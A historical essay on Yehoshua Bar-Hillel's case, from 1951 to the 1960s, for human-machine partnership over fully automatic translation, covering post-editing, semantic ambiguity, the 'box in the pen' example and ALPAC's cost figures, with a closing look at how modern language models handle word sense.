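# Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's case for human-machine partnership over fully automatic translation

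## The first proposal, 1951 to 1953: a machine dictionary and a human editor

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1915–1975) was a logician and one of the earliest full-time researchers on machine translation (MT), the use of computers to do all or part of the work of translating a text. From 1951 he argued that the field should give up either full automation or high quality rather than aim for both. Readers who only wanted the gist of a text could make do with automatic translation of lower quality. Readers who needed accuracy could have it if a machine and a human editor shared the work, an arrangement Bar-Hillel called a partnership.

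Bar-Hillel proposed the partnership in a handful of papers and talks from 1951 to 1953, before anyone had publicly demonstrated a translating computer. His influential argument that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible even in principle came in 1960.

### Weaver's memorandum and the post at MIT

American research on machine translation grew out of a memorandum of 15 July 1949 by Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) proposed using the new electronic computers to translate technical texts, where words have fewer meanings than they do in literature and readers will accept inelegant English. He thought "perfect" translation was "almost surely unattainable". Someone reading a page through a slit one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless, but the meaning becomes clear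 if the slit also shows enough words on either side. Weaver asked how large this number of words, N, has to be, a question that became important for Bar-Hillel.

MIT appointed Bar-Hillel in May 1951, according to the historian Hutchins (2001) in *Machine translation over fifty years*. Strictly, his job was to look into linguistic uses of computers in general, and Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, quotes his later remark that he "never wrote a program for MT". Bar-Hillel visited the American groups and surveyed the field in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1951), which covered results up to the end of 1951. He wrote the survey in January 1952 and circulated mimeographed copies. The journal printed it in its 1951 volume, which didn't appear until 1953.

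In June 1952 Bar-Hillel brought nearly everyone active in the field to MIT for a four-day conference. *The First Conference on Mechanical Translation* (Reifler 1952) lists eighteen participants. Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, had his own ideas about human editors.

The practical need was clearest in science, where too few people could both read, say, Russian and understand chemistry. Bar-Hillel guessed in the survey that the resulting "log jam" might cost research millions of dollars a year. Governments also wanted to skim enemy newspapers and propaganda quickly, and did not much mind errors. *The Conference on Mechanical Translation* (Reynolds, 1954), an IBM engineer's account, reports that one participant, Leon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system at the Nuremberg trials, doubted that translators were scarce outside specialised fields,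 apparently because the workload adjusted to the number available. His objection does not affect Bar-Hillel's main case, which concerned scientific papers, a specialised field.

### Pure and mixed translation

In the survey, Bar-Hillel divided MT into "pure" MT, in which no human intervenes between input and output, and "mixed" MT, in which a human does part of the work.

Bar-Hillel thought pure MT had to be less accurate because of semantic ambiguity. A word or sentence often has several possible meanings, each of which calls for a different translation. The German *Hahn* can be a cock, the hammer of a gun or a faucet. To choose among them, a machine would need to know how often words occur together in pairs, triples and so on. German had more than a million words in use, so the pairs alone would probably run into the billions, and no linguist had such figures. Without them the machine would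 have to learn, and learning machines were rudimentary. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) restated this as a need for trillions of bits of storage, for programs that learn, or for some mixture of the two. Either way the obstacle was the engineering of the day, and he ruled out accurate automatic translation only for the near future.

Bar-Hillel thought the output of pure MT might still be good enough for skimming, depending on the pair of languages, but that only extensive experiments could settle the question. He was annoyed that many capable people had dropped the subject when they learned that the full goal was unreachable, without noticing that less ambitious goals were still worthwhile.

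Bar-Hillel's survey gives three considerations for deciding which part of the work to give to the human where accuracy was essential. The more the human does, the simpler the machine can be. The human should work before the machine starts or after it finishes, and preferably not in the middle, because of the way people ran computers at the time. Bar-Hillel thought the third consideration was perhaps the most important: expert translators were in short supply, so the human partner should need to know only one of the two languages.

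This led him to distinguish three kinds of editor. A pre-editor knows the source language and prepares the text for the machine by clarifying its grammar and rearranging its words. A post-editor knows the target language and revises the machine's output by choosing among possible meanings and smoothing the style. A bilingual editor knows both languages and handles only the problems that remain.

Reifler wanted to give the pre-editor more to do. In his scheme, a mechanised dictionary would show a German reader the numbered senses of *Hahn* in German (1 for the animal, 2 for the gun, 3 for water). The reader would tag the word with the right number, and could thus choose its English translation without knowing any English. Bar-Hillel found it hard to foresee whether this could be made quick enough.

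A pre-editor and a post-editor could also work on either side of the machine, neither knowing the other's language. Even a bilingual editor could be useful, provided the job took only a small fraction of the time that a full translation would. Bar-Hillel's example was a bilingual chemist with a team of colleagues who each knew one language. If the chemist could get fifty Russian papers translated in the time it would take to translate one alone, the scheme was undoubtedly practical. Bar-Hillel thought the cheapest solution was to use pre- and post-editors for most of the text and a bilingual expert for the rest. Existing machinery could manage that, with no more time or money than a good bilingual translator would need.

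Bar-Hillel himself was interested in a machine whose only human partner was a post-editor. In 1953 he added that this might also be the most useful combination in practice, since English-speaking chemists were easier to find than chemists who read Russian.

### The post-editor's task in numbers

The number of possible translations makes the post-editor's task look hopeless at first. If the dictionary offers an average of two English renderings for each German word, which Bar-Hillel thought conservative, a 25-word sentence has 2^25, or 33,554,432, candidate translations, and a 60-word sentence has about 10^18. Reifler had begun with the post-editor but switched to the pre-editor in despair at numbers like these.

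The 1953 article lets readers try the post-editor's job. Bar-Hillel took a German sentence that begins "Die Antwort auf diese Frage hängt" and printed what a purely mechanical dictionary might produce, with one column of English for each German word. The first six columns are shown below. The German headings are only for orientation, since the post-editor would have seen only the English.

| Die | Antwort | auf | diese | Frage | hängt |
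|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | answer | on | this | question | hang (3rd person singular) |
| which | reply | (any preposition) | this one | problem | hang (2nd person plural) |
| who | | | the latter | demand | depend (3rd person singular) |
| | | | | inquiry | depend (2nd person plural) |

With the preposition held fixed, these columns allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations. Bar-Hillel counted about 50,000 for the whole sentence, and many millions if the prepositions vary too. (Multiplying out every column gives closer to 70,000, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Later in the sentence, the word for "different" can also be translated as "deceased". Yet most people who try it will get close to the correct reading: the answer to this question depends, for the optical and the electron microscope alike, on three different properties of the microscope.

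The explanation is that the editor reads the entries in each column, not every combination of them. The number of candidate sentences is the product of the column lengths, but the number of entries to read is only their sum, which is eighteen for the six columns above. If a neighbouring word is enough to settle each column, a 25-word sentence needs 25 small decisions.

As evidence that neighbouring words resolve a word's ambiguity, Bar-Hillel used a study that the philosopher Abraham Kaplan had written for the RAND Corporation in November 1950, later reprinted as *An Experimental Study of Ambiguity and Context* (Kaplan, 1955). Seven readers were given 140 English words from books of pure and applied mathematics. For each word they saw ten possible senses, some of them false, and marked the ones that could apply, first with the word alone and then with some of its context. With two words shown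 on either side, readers accepted on average 44 percent as many senses as they had for the word alone, compared with 47 percent when they saw the whole sentence. A few neighbouring words therefore reduced ambiguity about as much as the whole sentence did, which partially answers Weaver's question about N.

Bar-Hillel went further and supposed that one particular neighbouring word usually settles the sense, so the post-editor need look at only one other column. Kaplan did not test this directly, but one of his results fits it. Contexts made up only of words like "the" and "of" left 61 percent of the senses possible, while contexts that included a more substantial word left 46 percent.

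The study is weaker evidence than it seems that the post-editor's task is easy. In Kaplan's best case, with the most accurate readers and informative contexts, the average number of senses per word fell from about five and a half to one and a half or two. The calculation that gave 33 million candidates started from two meanings per word. Kaplan deliberately kept to closely related senses of a single word, and he expected context to work better on the cruder ambiguities between unrelated words with the same spelling, which helps Bar-Hillel's case. But Kaplan's readers saw ordinary English around each word, whereas a post-editor sees other columns that are themselves undecided. Kaplan also could not check whether the senses his readers kept were the right ones.

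### How far the evidence went

Besides citing Kaplan, Bar-Hillel wrote in the survey that he had been "able to show experimentally" that the post-editor's task was rather easy. In 1953 he described the same sample output as "tested on a small scale" and "fairly satisfactory". He did not report the number of subjects, times or error rates. Instead, he invited readers to try the sample themselves and compare their English with someone else's.

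The sample in the survey also tests only the human half of the partnership, because it is the output of a hypothetical machine that has already worked out the grammar of the German sentence, removed the grammatical ambiguities and put the words in English order. Such a machine would need what Bar-Hillel called an operational syntax, a set of rules applied in a fixed sequence to break a sentence into its parts. He compared it to the manuals that tell chemistry students how to analyse an unknown mixture step by step, and he admitted that no natural language had such a syntax in anything like complete form.

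Bar-Hillel was more cautious in his 1953 example, the microscope sentence, where he assumed the machine supplied only a dictionary. That sentence was of average difficulty or less, but German scientists often wrote sentences of sixty or seventy words, and on those the editor's load might turn out "too great for any practical purposes". He proposed having the machine do more of the grammar, which he was sure was possible after enough linguistic groundwork.

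The conference considered sample translations that Andrew Booth and Richard Richens, who worked in England, had produced word for word from some twenty languages with a mechanised dictionary. Some of the linguists told Reifler in private that they could not understand the samples, and he expected the time needed to make sense of such output to count seriously against the method. Victor Oswald, a Germanist at the University of California in Los Angeles, called word-by-word translation from German "literally impossible". Bar-Hillel thought Oswald too pessimistic and Booth and Richens too optimistic, and said that only much more experimentation would settle the question.

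Bar-Hillel himself raised a more damaging objection. *The Treatment of "idioms" by a Translating Machine* (Bar-Hillel, 1952) discussed phrases such as *es gibt*, which is literally "it gives" but means "there is". Adding "is" to the dictionary as a rendering of *gibt* would fix this phrase, but the German for "she gives a doll" could then come out as "she is a doll". In the discussion afterwards, he said that output that would "make sense but the wrong sense" was a greater danger than gibberish, because the post-editor would have no way of detecting the error. William Bull, who taught Spanish at the same university as Oswald, replied that one could live with such errors if they stayed below about 1 percent, but nobody in the room could say how common they would be.

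This is a central problem for the plan, since a post-editor who cannot read the original cannot check a plausible sentence against it. In *Looking back to 1952*, Hutchins concluded that Bar-Hillel was mistaken to assume the post-editor needed only one language, because good quality requires a reviser who can consult the source. He added that plausible mistranslations had been less of a danger in post-editing practice than people feared. This later experience makes the problem a little less serious, but it does not show that the editor could do without the source language.

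Rare words raised a similar difficulty. A dictionary of 10,000 well-chosen words would cover more than 90 percent of the words in an average German text, but Bar-Hillel was certain that many people were wrong to assume an intelligent editor could guess the rest. Because the missing words are rare, they are the hardest to predict and the most "loaded with information". With 10 percent of its words missing, a 25-word sentence would have two or three blanks, and these are likely to be the words for whatever the sentence is about.

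Oswald's partial answer was special glossaries for narrow subjects. He went through nearly a hundred German papers on brain surgery, and after the fourth, his list covered an average of 80 percent of the technical nouns in each new one. The editor would still have to guess about one technical noun in five. Bar-Hillel's reasoning left two solutions. Engineers could build a store large enough for the whole vocabulary, which he estimated at one to two million word forms for German, or the partnership could keep a bilingual expert for the remaining words. He expected engineers to solve the storage problem before long. Until they did, a partnership that left the grammar to the machine would still need a bilingual expert, who was hard to find.

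### "No more than mechanical aids"

Bar-Hillel presented his position to a general audience on 17 June 1952, at the public opening of the conference. In *Mechanical Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1952), he asked his listeners to imagine translating between two languages they did not know, using only grammar rules and a dictionary. They would usually end up with many versions of each sentence and no way to choose among them, like a secretary who checks a sum six times and hands her employer the six results. A machine could hardly do better, so he concluded that machine translation "means no more than mechanical aids to translation" and that only "some kind of brain-machine partnership" was in view.

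He then asked whether it would be cheaper to train more bilinguals, and said he did not know. But he wanted the research to continue even if every partnership turned out to be slower, more expensive and less accurate than a human translator under the conditions of the time. He reasoned that machines would get cheaper and human labour would probably get more expensive, so a partnership that was not yet competitive might become so later.

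The argument holds only if an editor needs fewer paid hours to repair a page than a translator at the same wage needs to translate it, a condition Bar-Hillel left unstated. Otherwise the partnership always costs more than conventional translation, because the machine's time must be paid for as well. Cheaper computers reduce that extra cost but do not remove it, and rising wages do not help because they raise both bills. Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, came close to this point when he wrote that output which is intelligible in principle has almost no practical value if it takes too much time and money to use. He needed to know the editor's time per page but had not measured it.

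## The 1960 survey: which goal to give up

Bar-Hillel left MIT for Jerusalem in 1953. In October and early November 1958 he returned to the United States to see how far the field had got, and visited almost every large American group except Reifler's in Seattle. He wrote up the trip for the US Office of Naval Research in *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), then expanded this draft into a published survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960).

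Bar-Hillel estimated that machine translation research had the equivalent of about three full-time workers in 1952 and cost little more than $10,000 that year. By the end of 1958 it had 200 to 250 and cost about $3 million a year, half of it in the United States. He admitted that some of these figures were guesses. Despite this growth, nobody had opened, or even planned, a translation centre where computers did part of the work. In an appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he put much of the blame on a goal that many researchers would not give up, which he called fully automatic, high quality translation (FAHQT). By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes.

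### Claims of success and how to test them

Much of the money had followed publicity. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The survey mentions this only in passing, as the likely reason the Soviet government took an interest. Bar-Hillel was blunter in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), an essay for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Without naming the event, he wrote that it had proved "nothing to the small group of experts" while turning MT into a contest of national prestige. He expected more such demonstrations and warned newspaper readers that they would be unable to judge the translations.

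His main target in the survey was Ariadne Lukjanow, who led one of four subgroups at Georgetown and claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation of Russian chemistry papers. Her method sorted Russian words into some 300 classes by meaning. Bar-Hillel accepted that such a fine classification would reduce semantic ambiguity, but not that it would eliminate it. At a recent demonstration, the machine had mostly translated texts whose words and sentence structures the group had analysed beforehand. When the group had prepared only a text's vocabulary, the output was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical. It also contained one or two serious errors, according to someone who had compared it with the Russian. Bar-Hillel relied on other people's accounts, since he had not attended and knew little Russian.

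Bar-Hillel saw two ways to test a claim like Lukjanow's. An outside body could choose a large and varied set of texts from the field, run them through the machine, and compare its output with a qualified translator's work. Or the group could publish its whole program. Lukjanow's group had done neither. In the draft, he promised that once he had the details of her procedure, he would need only a week to find a sentence in a Russian chemical text that it mistranslated or left ambiguous.

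Comparing many texts measures average quality, the standard by which Bar-Hillel had defined FAHQT. Publishing the program lets critics look for counterexamples, but a counterexample shows only that the program is imperfect. That was enough to refute Lukjanow, who claimed a unique and adequate translation every time, but not to show that a program was worse than a human translator.

Reifler's forecasts also annoyed Bar-Hillel. In August 1957, Reifler had predicted that the remaining linguistic problems would soon be solved for several important languages, and that in about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance and make typists unnecessary. Bar-Hillel replied that a reliable print reader was five years away by the best estimates he knew of, and he called such prophecies dangerous.

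### Two reasonable goals and one muddle

Bar-Hillel thought a group that recognised it would not achieve FAHQT soon had two "equally reasonable" choices. It could carry on for the sake of what it might learn about language, or it could switch to a more modest aim that it could reach. These choices called for different work, and he objected to the vague hope of achieving both aims with the same methods, which he thought wasted effort, time and money. He also disliked how researchers in America and Russia promoted basic linguistics to their funders as a route to better translation. He thought basic research deserved support anyway, and that most of it would go better if nobody worried about applications.

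The clearest case for the long-range ideal came from Bar-Hillel's old group at MIT, now led by Victor Yngve. The group held that a machine must first be able to analyse the grammar and meaning of both languages completely, and it put most of its effort into that. It drew heavily on Noam Chomsky's new work on grammar and developed a programming language, COMIT, for the purpose. Yngve wrote that some in the field believed translation "without human intervention" would "eventually" be possible. Bar-Hillel took him to be one of them and pointed out that "eventually" had no date attached. He agreed with the group that its insights into language were valuable in themselves and that some might also help practical MT. But he doubted that even a complete analysis would be enough. He thought that a program that could not learn would never produce consistently good translations, and that the group would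 therefore end up having to study learning machines.

He contrasted MIT with Ida Rhodes of the National Bureau of Standards, a mathematician and native Russian speaker who knew little modern linguistics and was not trying for FAHQT. He expected her program, once finished, to achieve much of what was achievable, and to do so efficiently. If he was right, practical translation needed much less theory than MIT supposed. But his evidence was thin, because Rhodes had published nothing and he was relying on a few conversations and an outline.

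### Where to divide the work

Bar-Hillel offered anyone who wanted practical results the same choice as in his first papers, between giving up full automation and giving up high quality. Lower quality was acceptable, for example, in military operations where speed mattered most and no translators could be hired at any price. Scientists, however, would not accept anything worse than the average human translation, and some already thought that too poor, so machine translations of scientific papers needed a post-editor. In the draft he proposed building a single special-purpose machine that could produce one kind of output for a post-editor and another for readers who would use it unedited.

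A group that chose partnership had to decide how to divide the work between human and machine. Bar-Hillel saw the possible divisions as a continuum. The best region depended on how well linguists understood the two languages and on the relative price of machine time and human time. He expected that region to shift steadily towards less human work, but saw no good reason to assume that the human share would ever reach zero.

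A little human work can save the machine a lot, as the full stop shows. A dot may end a sentence, mark an abbreviation or belong to a number. Most programs had to find where sentences ended before they could do anything else, and doing this automatically might be complex and costly. But as long as no machine could read print, someone had to type the text in anyway, and a typist who barely knew the language could mark the difference almost without slowing down.

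Bar-Hillel was willing to add a pre-editor, or even a bilingual post-editor, if the partnership could not compete without one, although this made MT less interesting as a theoretical problem. He complained that researchers had worked so hard to reduce the editor's share that they had hardly discussed whether a partnership with a large human share was already worthwhile. He had no measurements of his own on the best division of work between human and machine, and said that finding it would take a good deal of experimenting.

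### Compromising in the wrong direction

Many groups had also accepted that FAHQT was out of reach for now, but Bar-Hillel thought they had drawn the wrong conclusion. They reasoned that a machine that could not always be right should still produce a complete, smooth text with one translation for each sentence, and be right "95%" of the time. (The figure was a slogan in the field, and Bar-Hillel did not mean it literally.) A program could do this by printing the most frequent translation of any word it had failed to disambiguate, or by using rules of grammar and meaning that usually worked.

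Nothing marks the "5%" that the machine gets wrong. If a paper has 200 sentences, ten of them are mistranslated, and all 200 read equally well, finding the ten means checking every sentence against the original. Bar-Hillel had warned in 1952 that a post-editor would miss such errors. He repeated the warning in the draft, adding that someone might act on a mistranslation. In the published version he pointed out the danger to the reader.

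Bar-Hillel therefore wanted to give up polished output to keep reliability. The machine should often produce output that was rough, ungrammatical or full of alternatives, and leave the editor to choose. Where its output was grammatical and offered only one reading, it should be "fail-safe", a slogan he borrowed from Anthony Oettinger's group at Harvard, meaning about as reliable as the average qualified translator's work. The machine should never choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent one, even if the frequencies were accurate. It could pass the frequencies on to the editor if they were cheap to collect.

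This makes errors easier to find, but it takes more of the editor's time. Bar-Hillel recognised that too many alternatives would confuse the editor, but he could not say how many were too many.

Fail-safe output also depends on the machine having the right translation among its options. Bar-Hillel therefore saw a danger in specialised glossaries, which Oswald had recommended for technical papers. A chemistry glossary would give a Russian word only the English meaning it almost always has in chemistry. In the rare paper that used the word in another sense, the machine would print a sensible but wrong sentence. Readers would be less likely to suspect the error if the glossary was usually reliable. As far as Bar-Hillel knew, nobody had seriously tested how often this happened.

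Bar-Hillel also thought people overestimated how close they were to removing ambiguity. A twenty-word Russian sentence might start with a few tens of thousands of possible English versions. Suppose that after a program runs, sixteen of the words have one translation each and the other four have three. That leaves 3^4 = 81 versions, so the job looks more than 99 percent done. But on his assumptions, seven or eight of the words had only one translation from the start. The program had twelve or thirteen words to settle, and about a third of them are still ambiguous.

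In 1953 he had used the same arithmetic to show that the editor's task was smaller than the number of candidate sentences suggested, and in 1960 he used it to show that the machine's progress was also smaller than it appeared. The remaining words are also likely to be the hard ones. He called the mistake of overestimating this progress the "80% fallacy", a name he took from Bull and two colleagues. He argued that the last 20 percent takes many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent will never be solved. He estimated that existing methods could not reduce the number of ambiguous words in an average twenty-word sentence below five or six without seriously endangering quality, but he gave no data for this.

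### "The box was in the pen"

The best-known argument in the survey is meant to show why some ambiguity will always remain. In its example, a little boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen. Readers pick the playpen at once because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen but fits in a playpen. According to Bar-Hillel, no "existing or imaginable" program could make this choice, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

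This was also his answer to Weaver, who had supposed that enough neighbouring words would always determine a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that they would for an intelligent reader, for whom the author had written the text, but a machine could process the whole book and still lack the information that tells a reader how big a toy box is.

His colleagues' first reaction was to suggest giving the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same.

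This shows that nobody could store every fact, but a translation program may not need them all. In the pen example, the rough sizes of three objects would be enough. Sergei Nirenburg, who built translation systems on explicit models of the world, agreed in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation* (Nirenburg, 1996) that a complete database of world knowledge was unattainable, but argued that an incomplete one was still useful.

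Bar-Hillel's claim varies in strength. In the survey's main text, he says that FAHQT is unattainable altogether, while in the appendix he mostly speaks of the foreseeable future. In the draft, he makes an exception for machines with "quasi-human intelligence, knowledge and knowledgeability". The draft's version is the easiest to defend, because it specifies what a machine would need and leaves open whether anyone could build it.

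Bar-Hillel said he had no idea how often sentences like this occur, and was willing to believe that some scientific articles contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, he argued, anyone who promised the quality of a qualified translator would need a post-editor to do more than polish the output. He concluded this too quickly, because his standard was the average translator, mistakes included. A machine that sometimes misread words like "pen" might still match a human who made other mistakes. To rule that out, he needed to know how frequent and how serious the machine's errors would be.

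The example illustrates the case for the partnership well. Suppose a machine translating into French prints both *plume* (the writing tool) and *parc* (the playpen). A French editor who knows no English will easily choose the right word, because the choice depends on knowledge of boxes and pens that the editor has and the machine lacks.

### Learning machines

In the survey he set learning machines aside as too speculative. He returned to them in July 1962 at a NATO summer school in Venice, in the last of his *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*. He said a good translator needs mastery of both languages, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence. He had once hoped that a computer could manage the languages, and that authors unintentionally leave enough formal clues in their writing to make up for its lack of the other three, but it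 "just didn't turn out this way".

Bar-Hillel did not expect machine learning to close the gap. The best-known learning program of the day played checkers and improved with practice, but its inventor had given it the rules and a set of strategies, and practice only changed how it ranked them. Discovering a language's grammar from texts was a different task, and he called "induction" a magic word when applied to it. Children do master grammar by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking at most a few hundred thousand utterances. He attributed this to a brain that evolution had specially structured for language, in a way nobody understood well enough to copy. He called high-quality translation by learning machines "still-born", at least for machines built on principles known or foreseeable in 1962.

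### What systems trained on text have changed

Language models have since learned to resolve many such ambiguities from very large amounts of text, without anyone having to write the universal encyclopedia by hand. Nirenburg had not expected this either. In 1996 he predicted that the open-endedness of language would become a stumbling block for statistical methods. The models' success does less to undermine Bar-Hillel's remark about children, because they learn from far more language than any child hears.

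Bar-Hillel pointed out that the pen problem comes before translation proper, because the machine must first work out what the English word means. A test in English alone therefore bears directly on his claim. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the meaning of a word in context from a list of dictionary senses. Earlier specialised systems had stayed at around 79 to 83 percent for years. The leading models now score close to 95 percent, and the best scores 95.6. The list helps them, so these figures are an upper limit on how well they would do without it.

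Some of the remaining errors involve distinctions so fine that professional lexicographers also disagree about them. When Philippov and colleagues merged the finest senses into broader ones, a top model did about as well as the experts on three of the four sets of senses they tried. This broader test is closer to Bar-Hillel's example, since a writing instrument and a playpen are very different meanings of "pen".

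Tests on translation itself are harder to interpret. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a set of Chinese sentences for translation into English, with ambiguous words and grammar that take common sense to resolve. *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, beat the older GPT-4o on the ambiguous words by 2.00 points on COMET and 3.89 on BLEURT, two automatic measures of quality. Models that did not reason first did better on the ambiguous grammar, because the reasoning models tended to invent missing context.

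*New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found no significant difference between four models on the same kind of sentences. It also explains that the scores may mislead because both measures compare the output with one reference translation, so a good translation that is worded differently loses points. Such scores do not measure how often a model chose the right meaning, and newer models have surpassed all of these.

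The results on word meanings refute Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could determine them. They also weaken his argument that an editor will always be necessary, which now depends on whether a machine makes more frequent or more serious errors than a human translator.

His warning about smooth output did not depend on that claim. A better system makes fewer errors, but they are no easier to see. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) had experts judge three commercial models' translations of Galen, a Greek physician of the Roman period. The translations were broadly reliable for the main ideas, but critical errors were common in passages with specialised vocabulary, even where the translation was otherwise adequate. The study advises non-experts to check any claim that involves such terms against other scholarship. Ancient medical Greek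 is unusually hard to translate, so errors are probably rarer in most modern texts, but a reader who doesn't know the source language is no better able to spot them.

The danger he saw in glossaries also persists. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, gave nine models new meanings for familiar Mandarin nouns, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer", then asked for English translations. Even when the rest of the sentence fitted the familiar meaning, the models used the supplied one 64 percent of the time. The test is artificial and partly measures instruction-following, since some of the prompts told the models to follow the new definitions. But even when the prompt said to ignore the new definitions, the models used them in about 60 percent of all cases.

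Wu and colleagues also changed "means" to "may mean" in the prompt. The models' use of the supplied meaning then fell from 64 to 39 percent where the sentence fitted the familiar meaning, but only from 86 to 75 percent where it fitted the supplied one. The models made better use of context when the prompt gave the glossary entry as one possibility, which is how Bar-Hillel had wanted machines to present doubtful words to an editor.

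## What sharing the work cost: figures from 1959 to 1971

Bar-Hillel had recommended a human-machine partnership since his first papers without knowing what it would cost. By 1959 he had some discouraging figures from Oettinger's group at Harvard. The group's program looked up each Russian word in an automatic dictionary and printed its English equivalents. On a UNIVAC II, a large commercial computer, it ran at about 25 words a minute. Bar-Hillel put this at four to six times the speed of an expert translator, but computer time cost a hundred times as much as the translator's. The machine's output therefore cost roughly 17 to 25 times as much per word, and it still needed editing.

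Vincent Giuliano, who had just written a doctoral thesis on the Harvard system, estimated that a newer computer with a faster dictionary store could run 20 to 40 times as fast. Even then, a word-by-word version would cost slightly more than a good human translation. Bar-Hillel added that turning the word-by-word version into a passable text would probably cost almost as much as translating from scratch. Together, the two steps would cost nearly twice as much as a translator working alone.

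He therefore put his hopes in programs that did more than look up words. He believed that a winning combination needed a computer twice as cost-effective as the best available, a program that pooled what all the groups knew, and two or three years of work on input and output. He admitted that this belief was "somewhat irrational" because so many factors had not been evaluated.

The survey's conclusion sounds more confident. Bar-Hillel wrote that translation centres could open within three to five years if the groups pooled their knowledge and divided up the work. After a short period of subsidy, the centres would make considerable use of computers at competitive cost and would need far fewer expert bilinguals. He also thought that editing was unlikely in the near future to cost less than half as much as a human translation of equal quality.

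That second forecast leaves little money for the machine. Translation from Russian cost one to three cents a word in the United States. At two cents, editing would take at least one cent and typing the text into the computer about half a cent, leaving half a cent for everything else; at one cent a word, nothing would be left. He therefore thought the partnership would need a machine that could read print, which might cut the cost of input to a twentieth of a cent, and probably a special-purpose computer.

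### Counting the readers' time

Bar-Hillel was less hopeful two years later, in his 1962 essay. He wrote that no combination of machine and post-editor was economically feasible yet, or likely to become so soon unless researchers put much more thought into making the partnership efficient, instead of pursuing the more exciting goal of full automation. He had also stopped expecting much from mechanical print readers, because a typist can correct misprints that a machine could not handle. He still thought the partnership could match a human translator's quality, and occasionally exceed it when the rough output suggested a reading that a translator would have missed.

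In the essay, Bar-Hillel also roughly calculates the cost of machine translation without an editor. A human translator charges £2 for a page of Russian science, and the machine costs about the same. A hundred scientists read the page, and their time is worth £1 an hour. The human translation takes each of them six minutes, so reading costs £10 and the total is £12. The machine translation takes twelve minutes, so reading costs £20 and the total is £22. Assuming only twice the reading time favoured machine translation, since one report had estimated that it took four times as long to read.

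He remarked that a machine page at £1 would make little difference, which is true for a hundred readers but not for a few. Each reader of the machine version loses six minutes, or £0.10, so a saving of £1 on the page offsets the lost time of ten readers. Unedited output is therefore cheaper overall only with fewer than ten readers. If reading takes four times as long, it is cheaper only with three readers or fewer.

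At the same prices, the partnership struggled to compete. If editing brings the text up to the human standard, readers lose no time, so the machine and editor together only need to cost less than £2 a page. But by his 1960 estimate, the editing alone would cost at least £1. With the machine page also costing £1, the partnership could at best break even.

An American inquiry soon repeated the reading-time calculation with better data. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three government agencies that paid for most of the American research. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), gives the saving from unedited output, per thousand words, as

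S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

where C_H and C_M are the costs of the human and machine translations, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours it takes to read each version. The committee put the cheapest human translation at $21.60 and raw machine output at $7.63, a difference of $13.97. Readers cost $10 an hour and needed 0.16 hours instead of 0.08, so each one lost 80 cents. The saving disappears between 17 and 18 readers, and one agency routinely distributed 175 copies.

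The committee took the doubled reading time from an experiment by one of its members. It also cited a comprehension test by the American Institutes for Research, in which readers of raw output were only 21 percent slower. That figure would raise the break-even point to somewhere between 65 and 85 readers, depending on whether the 21 percent refers to speed or time. However, comprehension in the same test was 25 to 29 percent lower than with a human translation, and neither Bar-Hillel's calculation nor the committee's includes the cost of misunderstanding.

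### Translating against post-editing

ALPAC also measured how long editing took, which Bar-Hillel had needed to know in 1952. It sent out two passages from a Russian book on cybernetics, and 23 people, mostly professional translators, replied. They translated the first passage, of 1,135 words, from scratch. For the second, of 765 words, they corrected a machine translation with the Russian text supplied. They timed themselves on both. The mean speed was 8.7 words a minute for each task, so on average the machine translation saved no time.

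The average hides a large difference between fast and slow translators:

| | Translating (words a minute) | Post-editing (words a minute) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fastest translators | 16.3 | 10.4 | −36% |
| Four slowest translators | 5.3 | 8.5 | +60% |
| All 23 | 8.7 | 8.7 | none |

(The National Academy of Sciences report gives a loss of 34 percent and a gain of 37 percent, which do not match the speeds it reports. The second figure seems to come from dividing by the post-editing speed.) Some of the loss and gain is due to chance, because people picked for an extreme speed on one passage tend to be closer to average on the next. But post-editing speeds really were less spread out, ranging from 3.9 to 12.7 words a minute, compared with 4.2 to 19.5 for translating. The machine seems to have helped weak translators and slowed strong ones.

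The trial was small, and everyone translated one passage and edited the other, so a difference in difficulty between the passages could have hidden a saving. The committee did not compare the quality of the results. Lack of practice probably wasn't the problem, since the ten people who had edited machine output before were no faster than the rest.

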